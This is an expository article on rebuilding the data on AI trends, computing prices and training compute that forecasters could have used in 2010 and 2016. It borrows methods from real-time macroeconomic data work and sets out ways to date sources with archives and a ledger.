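# Reconstructing the AI trend data that forecasters had in 2010 and 2016

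## Data vintages and the measures of AI progress

Forecasts of artificial intelligence mostly extend trends in the price of computing, the amount of computing used for each new system, and scores on standard tests. Most of the long data series that show these trends today were compiled after 2018. They cover 2010 and 2016, but researchers worked out many of the figures for those years later, so forecasters then could not have used them. A fair judgement of how well people could have forecast AI in 2010 or 2016 must use the data available at the time.

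Macroeconomists ran into the same problem long ago. Croushore (2009), in *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis*, cites the transcript of the US Federal Reserve's October 1992 meeting, where policymakers worried that the economy was slipping back into recession. Later data show that gross domestic product (GDP, the economy's total output) grew 3.3% that year, but the figures available at the meeting were much weaker and made the worry reasonable. Economists dealt with this by keeping the old numbers. A vintage is a data series exactly as it stood on a stated date. A revision is the difference between a later vintage and an earlier one for the same past period.

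### How economists rebuilt the old data

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia produced the standard American collection. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, describe a set of quarterly snapshots, or vintages, that begins in November 1965. Each vintage holds the data as they existed on the 15th of the middle month of the quarter, because that is about when the panel of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters makes its predictions. The August 1968 vintage contains the data an economist could have looked up on 15 August 1968, in series that run from the first quarter of 1947 to the second quarter of 1968. The collection covers output and its components, the money supply, unemployment, consumer prices and interest rates.

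Collecting the data took eight years, although in principle the work was only typing. Old publications did not always give the release dates of the revised numbers they printed, and for a snapshot dated the 15th it matters whether a release fell in the second week of February or the third. *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (Croushore and Stark 2000), a companion article for lay readers, explains that when the timing was in doubt, the two compilers left a number out until they were sure of the date on which the public had it. This rule is cautious, because a missing figure makes the forecaster of the day look only slightly less informed than they were, whereas a figure included too early credits them with information they did not yet have.

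Student interns did much of the data entry for the Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*. Croushore and Stark then checked that components added up to totals and plotted growth rates to catch typing errors. The bank still updates the data set every month, and the St. Louis Fed runs a second archive, ALFRED.

### Reading a table of vintages

Croushore and Stark compared six vintages, each the last before the government overhauled its national accounts. The figures below are their average annual growth rates, in percent, for inflation-adjusted business fixed investment, which is what firms spend on buildings and equipment. Each rate is measured from the fourth quarter of the first year to the fourth quarter of the last.

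| Period | 1975 vintage | 1980 vintage | 1985 vintage | 1991 vintage | 1995 vintage | 1999 vintage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–54 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 1954–59 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1959–64 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| 1964–69 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| 1969–74 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 1974–79 | – | 3.9 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
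| 1979–84 | – | – | 4.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 1984–89 | – | – | – | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 1989–94 | – | – | – | – | 5.7 | 2.7 |

Each row shows how estimates of one figure changed across vintages. In the bottom row, investment growth from 1989 to 1994 is 5.7% a year in the 1995 vintage and 2.7% in the 1999 vintage. Compounded over five years, these rates give total increases of 32% and 14%. Both vintages appeared after the period had ended, so the difference comes only from changes in measurement.

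Each column shows what an economist would have seen on one date. An economist in late 1995 saw investment growth rise from 1.0% a year to 5.7%, a rate that tied for second-fastest of the nine periods. An economist in 1999 saw a modest recovery from 1.1% to 2.7%, the second-slowest of the nine. Extending the recent trend in each column would have produced very different forecasts.

The last entry in each column is the newest figure available at the time, but comparing these entries across columns can mislead because earlier figures are revised. In Croushore's quarterly data, the latest figure for US output in November 1965 was 609.1 (billions of constant dollars), for the third quarter of that year. Three months later, the first figure for the fourth quarter was 621.7, but the third-quarter figure had risen to 613.0. Growth for the quarter is 1.4% within the February 1966 column. Comparing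 the two first releases gives 2.1%, a rate that appears in neither vintage.

Every column also mixes figures that have been corrected many times, in the top rows, with figures that have never been corrected, in the bottom row. Clements and Galvão (2019), in *Data Revisions and Real-Time Forecasting*, quote a complaint about this from two other economists, Kishor and Koenig. A forecaster who fits a model mostly to old, corrected figures and then applies it to the newest, raw ones is using it on a different kind of data from the kind it was built for.

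### Why the figures change

The routine revisions come from new source data. The government first reported that US output grew at an annual rate of 5.2% in the first quarter of 1977. By August 1977 the figure was 7.5%, and by August 1979, after tax returns and other records had come in, it was 8.9%. The periodic overhauls then raised it to 9.6% in late 1980 and lowered it to 5.6% by early 1986, as Croushore and Stark recount. In 2000 it was 5.0%, so comparing only the first and last figures would hide the large revisions in between.

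Definitions change too. In October 1999 the government began to count software bought by businesses as investment instead of an office expense. This raised measured growth over the previous two decades, although neither the economy nor the records of what firms had spent had changed.

A third cause, a change of method, explains most of the fall from 5.7% to 2.7%. To add computers to other goods, statisticians must value both at some set of prices. Until 1996 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis used the prices of a single base year for the whole series. Steindel's *Chain-weighting*, a December 1995 explainer from the New York Fed, gives the example of an economy that makes only potato chips and computers. Between 1987 and 1992 its output goes from 12,000 bags and 4 computers to 13,000 bags and 8 computers. At 1977 prices, when a bag cost $2 and a computer $10,000, output rises from $64,000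 to $106,000, or 66%. At 1992 prices, when a bag cost $3.50 and a computer $1,250, it rises from $47,000 to $55,500, or 18%. Growth is faster at the old prices because they give much more weight to computers, whose price has collapsed and whose output has therefore soared.

The new method, chain weighting, calculates each year's growth using that year's prices and again using the previous year's, then averages the two. In Steindel's example, a simplified version gives growth of about 23% over the same five years. In the real economy, the official price index for office and computing machinery had been falling by 11% a year since 1985 while real spending on it grew by 21% a year, so the change affected investment more than output as a whole. Croushore and Stark single out computers in explaining the drop. This is relevant to AI because falling computing prices are among the main things forecasters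 want to measure.

An economist using the November 1995 vintage would have seen the high figure of 5.7%, but could also have read a published warning about it. In July 1995, Landefeld and Parker had announced the new method on the bureau's behalf in *Preview of the Comprehensive Revision of the National Income and Product Accounts*. They explained that the old weights overstated recent growth and that the new ones would lower the contribution of equipment, including computers. A vintage is therefore only part of a forecaster's information set, which is everything we assume the forecaster could have used on the date in question.

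### News and noise

Whether a forecaster could have predicted a revision depends on why the early figure differed from the final one. *News or Noise?* (Mankiw and Shapiro, 1986) distinguishes two cases. In the first, the early figure is the true value plus a measurement error, as when an agency reports an incomplete sample without adjustment, and later revisions remove this noise. In the second, the early figure is already the best forecast of the final figure possible from the data available at the time, so revisions reflect news that the forecaster could not have predicted from that data.

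The two leave different traces. Under noise, an unusually high first figure tends to come down later, so the first figure helps to predict its own revision. Under news it doesn't. The spread of the series differs as well: forecasts are smoother than the thing they forecast, so revisions that carry news make a series more variable, while revisions that remove noise make it less so. Clements and Galvão give the usual test as a regression:

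final figure − first figure = α + β × first figure + error

If β differs reliably from zero, the revisions are not pure news. The matching test for noise replaces the first figure with the final one on the right-hand side.

Mankiw and Shapiro applied this reasoning to US gross national product, the headline measure of the time, from the end of 1975 to 1982. The revisions looked like news, because neither the early estimates nor interest rates nor share prices did much to predict them. They were also large. When the estimate made 15 days after the quarter showed no growth, there was still an 18% chance that the final figure would show growth above 2%. Clements and Galvão report a later test of 25 economic variables, in which the revisions looked like news for nine variables and like noise for seven, with no clear answer for the rest.

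The distinction between noise and news affects whether forecasters are to blame for relying on a figure that was later revised. Those who take a noisy figure at face value make an avoidable mistake, because they could have discounted it, but nobody can discount for news. However, Mankiw and Shapiro deliberately used series that the bureau kept on constant definitions, so their result covers revisions from better source data but not redefinitions. Croushore adds in *Real-Time Forecasting* that the big periodic overhauls are the most significant revisions and that the standard statistical models do not describe them.

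### Testing a forecast on the data of its day

A real-time test of a forecasting method uses only the data vintage available at the time. A pseudo-real-time test uses today's data up to the same date, including all later corrections. Robertson and Tallman made this distinction in the Atlanta Fed's *Economic Review* in 1998, after finding that a comparison of two models of industrial production gave quite different results on the two kinds of data.

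The best-known demonstration concerns the US index of leading economic indicators, which combines series such as new orders, housing permits and share prices that tend to turn before the economy does. The index predicted output well when tested on revised data. In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) repeated the test with the provisional figures available at each date and found that the index performed substantially worse. Croushore gives two reasons. Early releases of the index could differ greatly from later ones, and its compilers had changed its components after it failed to predict recessions, so the revised index "predicted" downturns that they already knew about.

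That second reason is disputed. McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, argue that the compilers mostly swapped components because better data had appeared or old series had deteriorated. Both worked at the Conference Board, which publishes the index, but their evidence comes from the index as originally published, which did improve forecasts of a broad measure of current activity. They also concede that the new components of 1996 happened to remove two false alarms from the historical record. *Real-time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011) reports predictive power for industrial production itself, one to six months ahead, between 1989 and 2009. So the index is probably more useful than Diebold and Rudebusch's result suggested, at least since 1989, though showing this still required the published vintages.

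The choice of data matters much more in some cases than in others. Croushore and Stark ran a simple model that forecasts the next year's output growth from the previous four quarters, once on real-time data and once on the August 1999 vintage. Measured against the 1999 figures, the typical error (root mean square) was nearly the same, at 2.38 percentage points with real-time data and 2.40 with revised data. Within some five-year periods, however, the errors differed by around 0.2 points.

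The errors changed more with the choice of which figures to treat as true. The same forecasts missed by 2.80 and 2.85 points when judged against the last figures available before the next overhaul of the accounts. Croushore and Stark think either choice is defensible, since one can argue that a forecaster shouldn't have to predict changes in accounting method. *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions* (2020), which uses more elaborate models, finds that the ranking of methods changes between the two kinds of test and that accurate forecasting is substantially harder in real time.

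Pseudo-real-time work is most misleading in comparisons with past forecasters. Croushore complains that many papers show a new model beating the Survey of Professional Forecasters when, in most cases, the model's advantage comes from a recent data set that the people in the survey never had. The same objection applies to an analyst today who fits a smooth curve to AI data up to 2016 and concludes that the experts of 2016 should have known better.

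Some economists want an even stricter standard. *Real-Time Real Economic Activity* (2020) argues that a credible test must also exclude models, tools and judgement that came later, and that only forecasts recorded at the time fully meet this condition. It therefore calls even tests on genuine vintages "pseudo real time". Robertson and Tallman's older sense of the term is still used, for instance in *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares machine learning with a standard model of inflation. The restriction on tools is important, since choosing a method in 2026 because it would have worked in 2016 introduces hindsight, even if the test uses only data available in 2016.

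### What there is to measure in AI

AI forecasts rely mainly on four quantities. One is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one AI system, that is, to adjust its internal numbers until it performs its task well. Training compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on real numbers in floating-point form (the computer's version of scientific notation). Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. The two units are easy to confuse because many sources write "FLOPS" for either. A machine that sustains 10^13 FLOP/s for ten days, or 864,000 seconds, performs 8.64 × 10^18 FLOP. Some authors prefer the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so the ten-day run is a tenth of a petaflop/s-day.

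Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys. Performance scores record how well systems do on a fixed task, such as the share of test photographs that a program labels correctly. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a later system reach the same score with less training compute. Researchers can't measure it directly and have to infer it by comparing systems across years, which makes it the least reliable of the four measures.

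People usually report growth in these quantities as a doubling time, the time that a quantity growing at a constant rate takes to double. It equals the elapsed time multiplied by the logarithm of 2 and divided by the logarithm of the growth factor. If training compute grows tenfold (one order of magnitude) in five years, the doubling time is 5 × 0.301 ÷ 1, or about 1.5 years. If a later correction to one endpoint cuts that growth to fivefold, the doubling time becomes 5 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699, or about 2.2 years. Over the next decade, the original rate implies a hundredfold increase and the corrected rate a twenty-fivefold increase, so a factor-of-two error in the historical data becomes a factor-of-four error in the forecast.

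The economists' methods carry over up to this point. The main difference is that statistical agencies published output figures throughout, so every vintage since 1965 has a column of numbers, whereas several AI series did not exist on the earlier dates. The cutoff dates here are 31 December 2010 and 31 December 2016, and a source counts for a given date only if it was public by then. Both columns are blank for training compute, because researchers first compiled such series in 2018. The series that exists now is a backcast, meaning that it was compiled later and assigns values to earlier years. Computing prices are closer to the economists' case, since long series were in print before 2010.

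When a column is blank because nobody had yet compiled the measure, there is no revision to calculate. A pseudo-real-time test then assumes that the forecaster had thought of the measure, gathered the data and picked out the systems worth including, which is a worse error than using slightly wrong numbers. Someone compiling the data in retrospect knows which lines of research succeeded, much as the maintainers of the leading index knew which recessions it had missed. The raw data may still have been public at the time, scattered across papers, chip specifications and price lists from which a determined person could have worked out a rough trend. Croushore and Stark could start from official publications that printed the series they wanted, but reconstructing the training compute data requires first finding the separate documents and the date each became public.

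## How to establish what was public on a given date

Rebuilding a vintage from scattered documents takes five steps: fix the cutoff date, choose the information set, find the version of each source that existed on that date, record it in a ledger, and grade the evidence. The first two steps should come before any search for data, because someone who has already found an attractive source may shift the date or widen the set to include it.

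### Fixing the cutoff date

A source counts as public from the first day an ordinary reader could get it, which is often well before formal publication. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) tracks how many papers report results on standard robot tests. It dates each paper by its first appearance on arXiv, a free online archive of research papers, because conference and journal dates can lag by months or years. The gap was shorter for *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), an early paper on how one might extrapolate AI progress. Miles Brundage posted it in December 2015, and the workshop that formally published it met on 13 February 2016.

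Some papers have dates on both sides of a cutoff. The Santa Fe Institute lists an analysis of long-run computing data by Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues as working paper 10-11-030, a number that suggests November 2010. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) has the same four authors and a nearly identical abstract, but the manuscript's title page is dated 22 April 2011. According to MIT's library record, this paper was submitted in June 2011 and published in September 2011, and the library received its copy on 22 November 2016. Another library's catalogue wrongly lists that last date as the publication date.

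Only the working paper could fall inside the 2010 cutoff, but its serial number is weak evidence of its date, and the text may have changed by April. The cautious rule that Croushore and Stark followed keeps the paper out of the 2010 vintage unless a copy from that year turns up.

Many books and conference volumes are dated only by year, which is enough to place them before or after a 31 December cutoff. The printed year is sometimes later than the year the source became public, as with the 2016 copyright notice on Brundage's paper, but that error can only wrongly exclude a source.

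### Three possible information sets

The narrowest information set contains only series that someone had compiled and published by the cutoff. It most closely matches what Croushore and Stark collected for the American economy. Two analysts working separately should arrive at much the same list, and neither has to guess what a forecaster might have thought of doing. For AI, though, this set contains no data on training compute.

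A wider set adds series that a diligent forecaster could have compiled from public documents, since gathering data is part of a forecaster's job.

The main objection to the wider set is that it brings in hindsight about which papers mattered. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe the same problem in search engines. They searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to pages from before December 2018. The city's Institute of Virology still featured prominently, although it became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. They suspect that the search engine uses later information to rank old pages. Similarly, an analyst looking for the important AI papers of 2010 will make a selection that reflects what happened later, even if every document is genuine and correctly dated.

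Defenders of the wider set can reply that the narrow one understates what people could have known. There is direct evidence of this for 2016. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, a commentary from the Future of Life Institute, Brundage noted that the largest version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, ran on 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary processors, more computing power than any earlier Go program had reported using. He used these figures to ask how much of AlphaGo's advance came from hardware, so at least one forecaster was already reading papers for their hardware counts. However, the figures describe the machines AlphaGo used to play, and estimating training compute requires knowing what hardware was used in training, how long it ran and how fully it was used.

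The analyst can reduce hindsight by using a fixed selection rule, such as taking every paper in a given conference volume or every system discussed in a survey article of the time, instead of choosing systems by their later fame. The choice of what to measure can still involve hindsight.

The widest set also includes what insiders knew, such as unpublished results, hardware orders and private data. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), a study of what language models cost to run, notes that the firms that test these models keep some information, including past prices, hidden or hard to reach. Insider knowledge is the right standard for judging a forecast by someone who worked at a leading laboratory, but a poor one for judging anyone else's. It is also hard to reconstruct, since much of it surfaces years later in recollections that hindsight may have influenced.

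For most purposes, it is best to run a test on both the narrow set and the wider one. The result on the narrow set shows what a forecaster could have done with published series, and the difference between the two results shows how much the forecaster would have gained by gathering more data.

### Why a date filter on a search engine is not enough

Searching the web with a date limit is an unreliable way to establish what was public on a given date, because the results often contain later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this with 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. For each question, they limited Google to pages from before the day the question opened and collected about 100 pages. A language model then checked the pages and found later information in a third of them. At least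 one page gave a major clue to the outcome for 71% of the questions, and at least one gave the answer outright for 41%. With DuckDuckGo, these figures were 81% and 55%.

Some sites had updated an old page without changing its date. Others had left an old article alone but added a box of links to recent news beside it. Some pages showed the wrong date for their last update. One gave 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Even an omission could reveal later information. For example, a timeline running to 2025 showed no war between the United States and Iran, which suggested that none had happened by then.

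The leaks made the model's measured skill look much better. El Lahib and colleagues gave a language model 93 yes-or-no questions and graded its probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared error. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with clean pages, little better than guessing, and 0.11 with the pages that leaked most.

The problem was worse for older cutoffs. About 46% of the pages Google returned for 2021 cutoffs contained information from after the cutoff, compared with 27% for 2025 cutoffs. The audit didn't test cutoffs before 2021, but pages from 2010 and 2016 have had much longer to change. A search engine is still useful for learning that a source exists, but the dated copy has to come from somewhere else.

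### Where dated copies survive

The Internet Archive has saved copies of web pages since the mid-1990s. A copy saved before the cutoff is strong evidence of what the page showed then, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the page wasn't public. *Carbon Dating The Web* (SalahEldeen and Nelson, 2013) gives three reasons why an archive's first copy doesn't show when a page appeared: archives miss many pages, they often reach a page long after it goes up, and they sometimes hold back their copies for 6 to 12 months. In earlier work, the share of pages with at least one archived copy ranged from 16% to 79%, depending on where the sample came from.

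The two researchers therefore combined six kinds of evidence, including archived copies, the first tweet of a link and the date that the web server reports. The server's date is unreliable, because many servers are set to report recent dates to attract search engines. The researchers also used the date of the first archived link to the page from another site, since the page must have existed by then. In a test on 1,200 pages of known age, the combined method produced a date for 76% and the correct date for 33%.

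Charts on an archived page need a separate date check, because the archive may have saved the page's files at different times and the displayed date usually applies only to the main text. Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2014), in *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence*, found embedded files that were several years older or newer than the page itself. A page saved in 2010 could therefore display a graph from 2013.

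Wikipedia keeps a time-stamped record of every revision of an article's text, and this is usually more complete than any outside archive. *Bringing Web Time Travel to MediaWiki* (Jones, Nelson and colleagues, 2014) describes a page on a fan site that uses MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. Editors revised the page 29 times between May and December 2009, but the Internet Archive has no copies between April 2009 and March 2010. An old revision normally loads the current version of each image, so a table typed into the article is safer evidence than a chart.

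A page history can show that a figure was public, but not that it was correct. The research group AI Impacts copied Wikipedia's table of computing costs as it stood on 2 March 2015, and called the table dubious in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015). The group spent half an hour trying and failing to confirm the latest entry, which was less than a tenth of any current price it could find. The entry still belongs in a 2016 vintage of the data, since a forecaster could have read and believed it.

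arXiv numbers each revision of a paper and keeps the old versions available. The usual link opens the newest version, but the paper's identifier shows only the month of the first. *The Price of Progress* first appeared in November 2025, but the current version is dated 24 March 2026 and cites work from 2026. Not every paper is on arXiv, either. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that about 80% of papers from three leading machine learning conferences between 2022 and 2024 are there, and the share was probably lower in 2010. For papers that aren't on arXiv, the date has to come from the conference proceedings.

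Printed books and proceedings are useful evidence because nobody can quietly correct them after publication. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, published in 2005, contains a chart of processor clock speeds with a projection to 2016, taken from a 2002 industry report. Actual speeds fell far short of the projection. A website might have replaced the chart, but every copy of the book still shows it. However, printed data are already old on publication day, later editions may differ, and charts often appear without the numbers behind them.

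### Two price histories rebuilt from archived pages

For *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), AI Impacts used the Internet Archive to recover a data series that nobody had kept. PassMark, a company that runs speed tests on computer parts, publishes a list of the graphics cards that give the most performance per dollar, and the list changes as prices do. AI Impacts collected old versions of this page and put them in order by date.

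Prices were from the day of each copy, so an old card might look like good value only because shops were clearing their stock. The best scores fluctuated, with cheap cards appearing one year and vanishing the next, which suggested errors in the data. AI Impacts therefore tracked the 95th percentile of the top 50, roughly the third-best card on each list. By that measure, performance per dollar doubled every 3.7 years up to early 2017. Twice during the wider project, the same benchmark also gave substantially different results at different times, apparently because its makers had updated it.

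AI Impacts also admits to a bias that affects every reconstruction. Whenever its researchers got an unbelievable result, they looked for the mistake and fixed it, so the remaining mistakes are likely to be those that gave believable results. The bias may be worse for someone rebuilding the 2016 data today, because they have a firm idea of what the trend should look like. One remedy is to check the entries that look right as carefully as those that look wrong.

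AI Impacts published the series in November 2017, so it is not part of the narrow information set for 2016. Most of its source pages were already online in 2016, so the wider set includes a shorter version.

Gundlach and colleagues did the same kind of work on much more recent data. They wanted past prices for language models, which companies set per token (a word or piece of a word). The firm Artificial Analysis lists these prices, and the Internet Archive held copies of its pages from April 2024 to November 2025. Even over this short period, many of the archived pages failed to load. The full list of prices from each provider had not survived, so the researchers could recover only the lowest price for each model. They found no past prices for tokens that a provider has stored from an earlier request, so they used current prices where these mattered.

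They also cleaned the data by removing prices of zero, which they took to be promotions, and price rises that occurred when a cheap provider stopped offering an old model. Those choices suit their aim of measuring how fast technology lowers the cost of a given level of performance. A vintage, however, should keep the promotions and the price rises because a forecaster on the day would have seen them.

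### When the data are gone

The data behind some published charts is unavailable. In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber published a chart of computing speed per dollar on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. They wanted to use a similar series from a 2012 book by Kurzweil, but they couldn't find his sources or tell whether he had adjusted for inflation. Instead they extended an academic data set from 2006 with prices from four hardware websites. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014) links to their raw data, but AI Impacts marks the file as not currently available.

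AI Impacts corrected a typing error in the surviving chart, then read its end points to recover the overall growth rate. The post also names the websites, so an analyst could look for archived copies of their price lists. Neither method recovers the exact numbers that a reader could have downloaded in 2014.

Overwriting can destroy data as thoroughly as deletion. Paleka and colleagues mention the energy company Enron, which drastically restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many financial databases now hold only the corrected figures, although investors at the time acted on the false ones.

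The largest recent loss of AI records is Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to their software and ranked their results on thousands of standard tests. It opened in 2018 and joined Facebook's AI division in 2019, promising to remain neutral, open and free. Its owner, Meta, closed it around 24 July 2025, according to *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*, a page by the rival service CodeSOTA. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) describes the lost information, including the historical tables of results, as not fully recoverable. Outside volunteers had contributed many of the entries, so the original papers don't contain them. Old data files from the site remain on GitHub.

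The closure does limited harm to a reconstruction of 2010 or 2016. The site did not exist in either year, so its tables for those years were already backcast series, and most of the papers that first reported the results are still available. The closure did remove a convenient index to those papers. Niels Rogge, who works at the AI company Hugging Face, is rebuilding the site with AI agents that read papers and assemble the rankings, which he then checks. The new tables will be another backcast, with its own date and errors. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, which describes a similar project, warns that the leaderboard may merge results obtained under different test conditions, and that even people find such mismatches hard to spot.

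### What a dated forecast cites

A forecast written before the cutoff also records the data its author used. Brundage's paper is especially useful for 2016 because he looked for quantitative evidence about AI progress. He reviewed the existing surveys and predictions and thanked several people who worked on AI forecasting, including Katja Grace of AI Impacts. If a well-known series on training compute had existed in late 2015, he or one of them would probably have known of it.

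He cites none. He relies on a 2013 study by Grace for the relation between hardware and software. It found that in several areas better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. He cites a 2013 statistical study by Nagy and others for the claim that many technologies improve exponentially. He mentions DistBelief, Google's system for training neural networks on large clusters of computers, as an example of software that lets researchers use more hardware, but gives no operation counts. He argues that a model of AI progress should include hardware as a separate variable, and that building such a model would require gathering more data.

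*Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2020 research agenda, reports that few people had tried to model progress in the field. It names Brundage's paper first and then simple extrapolations, the earliest from 2018. This makes it much more likely that the 2016 column for training compute is blank because no series existed, not because every copy has disappeared.

Citations can also identify the version that an author read. Brundage gives the dates on which he consulted several websites, mostly 23 October 2015, and specifies the second version of one arXiv paper and the third version of another. But his reference list omits Grace's 2013 study, which appears in the body of the paper, so anyone who collected only the list would miss the one source that quantifies algorithmic progress. A missing citation is weaker evidence than a present one, since authors leave out things they know.

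### A page with the wrong date

A figure added to a web page later can easily be mistaken for one that was public on the page's original date. AI Impacts posted *Trends in the cost of computing*, one of the most convenient sources on computing prices, on 10 March 2015, and the copy on its original website gives only that date. The page opens with the claim that computing power per dollar has grown tenfold about every four years over the last quarter of a century, then adds that growth has recently slowed to a factor of ten every 10 to 16 years. Further down, it attributes the slower rate to data from around 2011 to 2017, so that rate must have been added after the posting date.

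That addition can't have been written in March 2015, because a text can't be older than the newest event or figure in it, whatever date its heading gives. A second copy, on the group's wiki, is marked "last updated 11 June, 2022", a date missing from the first copy. The slower rate matches the finding that AI Impacts published in November 2017, which its blog post *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* presents as a surprise. The addition also conflicts with the older part of the page, whose summary still compares four long-run data sets and concludes that all the estimates for recent decades fall between 3.5 and 4 years.

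An analyst who trusted the heading would assume that forecasters in 2016 knew about a slowdown that AI Impacts had not yet reported. Over ten years, computing per dollar would grow about 300-fold at the older rate, compared with 4- to 10-fold at the slower one.

### Keeping the ledger

A ledger makes this kind of mistake easier to catch because it records the date of a figure separately from the date of the copy the analyst read. Each row holds one figure. The table below lists the ledger's columns from top to bottom, with an entry for the AI Impacts page.

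| Column | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The figure, with its unit | Computing power per dollar grows tenfold about every 4 years |
| Period described | The years the figure covers | About 1990 to 2015 |
| Date first public | The earliest date the evidence supports | 10 March 2015, from the page's own heading |
| Version consulted | The exact copy the analyst read | AI Impacts wiki copy, last updated 11 June 2022 |
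| Later value | A later source's figure for the same period | Still about 4 years, in AI Impacts' page of November 2017 |
| Reason for change | New data, new definition, new method or corrected error | No change |

The slower rate of "10 to 16 years" needs its own row. It describes different years and comes from graphics cards alone, so entering it as the later value would record a revision that never happened. It first became public in November 2017, after both cutoffs.

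The version column matters because web pages keep changing after the analyst has read them. For example, one copy of AI Impacts' 2017 page on the group's wiki has a modification stamp of 7 June 2023, which a later copy lacks. The version at the older address has no date in its text, and a reader's comment below it discusses a Google product launch of February 2018. Saving a copy of each page on the day of reading avoids the problem.

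The last step is to grade the evidence for each date. A figure is confirmed if it appears in a copy fixed before the cutoff, such as a printed book, a numbered arXiv version, a Wikipedia revision or an archived page. It is corroborated if the surviving copy is later but another source from before the cutoff quotes the same number. It is self-dated if the only evidence is the date on the page. It is reconstructed if an analyst worked it out afterwards from documents that were public at the time, so it belongs only in the wider information set.

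The four-year figure in the table is self-dated because the page has changed since 2015, possibly including its opening lines. An archived copy from before the end of 2016 with the same wording would change its status to confirmed.

Croushore and Stark could leave out any number whose date was in doubt because they had thousands of others. AI data are so sparse that the same rule might leave almost nothing, so it is better to keep the doubtful entries and label them. The analyst can then run each test twice, once with every row and once with only the confirmed and corroborated rows. If the results differ, the conclusion depends on figures that forecasters may not have had.

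## The price of computing in 2010 and 2016, and how the figures changed

Computing prices are the easiest part of the reconstruction, because forecasters in both 2010 and 2016 had access to published series that went back to the 1940s or earlier. But later researchers found quite different growth rates, partly because they studied other chips and measured them differently.

The older series mostly give speed in MIPS, or million instructions per second. An instruction is a basic processor step, such as adding two numbers or moving one to another place in memory. Newer series use FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. Most authors report how long computing speed per dollar takes to grow tenfold, which is 3.32 times the doubling time.

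### What forecasters could read in 2010

The longest series came from William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, compared 107 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of the day. No single speed test covers that range, so he spliced several together. For the early machines he used a formula by Hans Moravec, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University:

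speed = (6 + log₂ memory + word length) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)

For early machines, Nordhaus divided roughly the amount of information, in bits, that one instruction handles by the average time per operation in a program that does seven additions for every multiplication. For later machines he used MIPS ratings and then benchmarks, which time a computer on a set of tasks. His price is the inflation-adjusted cost of owning and running the machine.

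On this measure, computing per dollar grew by 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, or tenfold in about 5.3 years. The rate after 1980 is less certain. Nordhaus writes that it was 58% a year and that this multiplies computing power by 100 each decade, or tenfold in five years. AI Impacts, working from a chart in a copy of the 2001 paper, put growth since 1980 at around 80% a year, or tenfold in four years. Both figures probably describe the same result, because Nordhaus estimated the rates by fitting a line to logarithms, and a logarithmic rate of 58% is the same as ordinary growth of 79%.

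The revised version, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), covers 253 devices and explicitly states that all its growth rates are logarithmic, warning that these differ considerably from ordinary percentages when growth is fast. The cost of a computation fell at a logarithmic rate of 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64% a year after that, far faster than in the official price indexes. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303, so at the later rate computing per dollar grows tenfold in 2.303 ÷ 0.64, or 3.6 years. Reading the 64% as ordinary annual growth in computing per dollar would give 4.7 years, and a 140-fold increase over a decade instead of a 600-fold one.

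A reconstruction therefore has to record which version of Nordhaus's work it uses. In an intermediate version dated 4 March 2002, *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2002) changed the century's growth from "over 30 percent" a year to between 30 and 35 percent.

Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published another long series in 2006, in MIPS per dollar at 2004 prices. They kept only the machines that beat every earlier one, then fitted a constant growth rate. This selection makes a patchy record easier to use, because someone compiling the series needs to find only the best machines. One entry, for a server sold in 2001, was wrong. Magee confirmed the mistake in 2009, but Nagy and colleagues mention it in a manuscript dated April 2011. Unless an earlier public correction turns up, the 2010 vintage should keep the wrong number.

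In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil differed from Koh and Magee on the shape of the curve. He held that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially, so his claim doesn't give a single time for a tenfold increase. A constant rate fitted to the data in his 1999 book gives a tenfold increase every 6.7 years.

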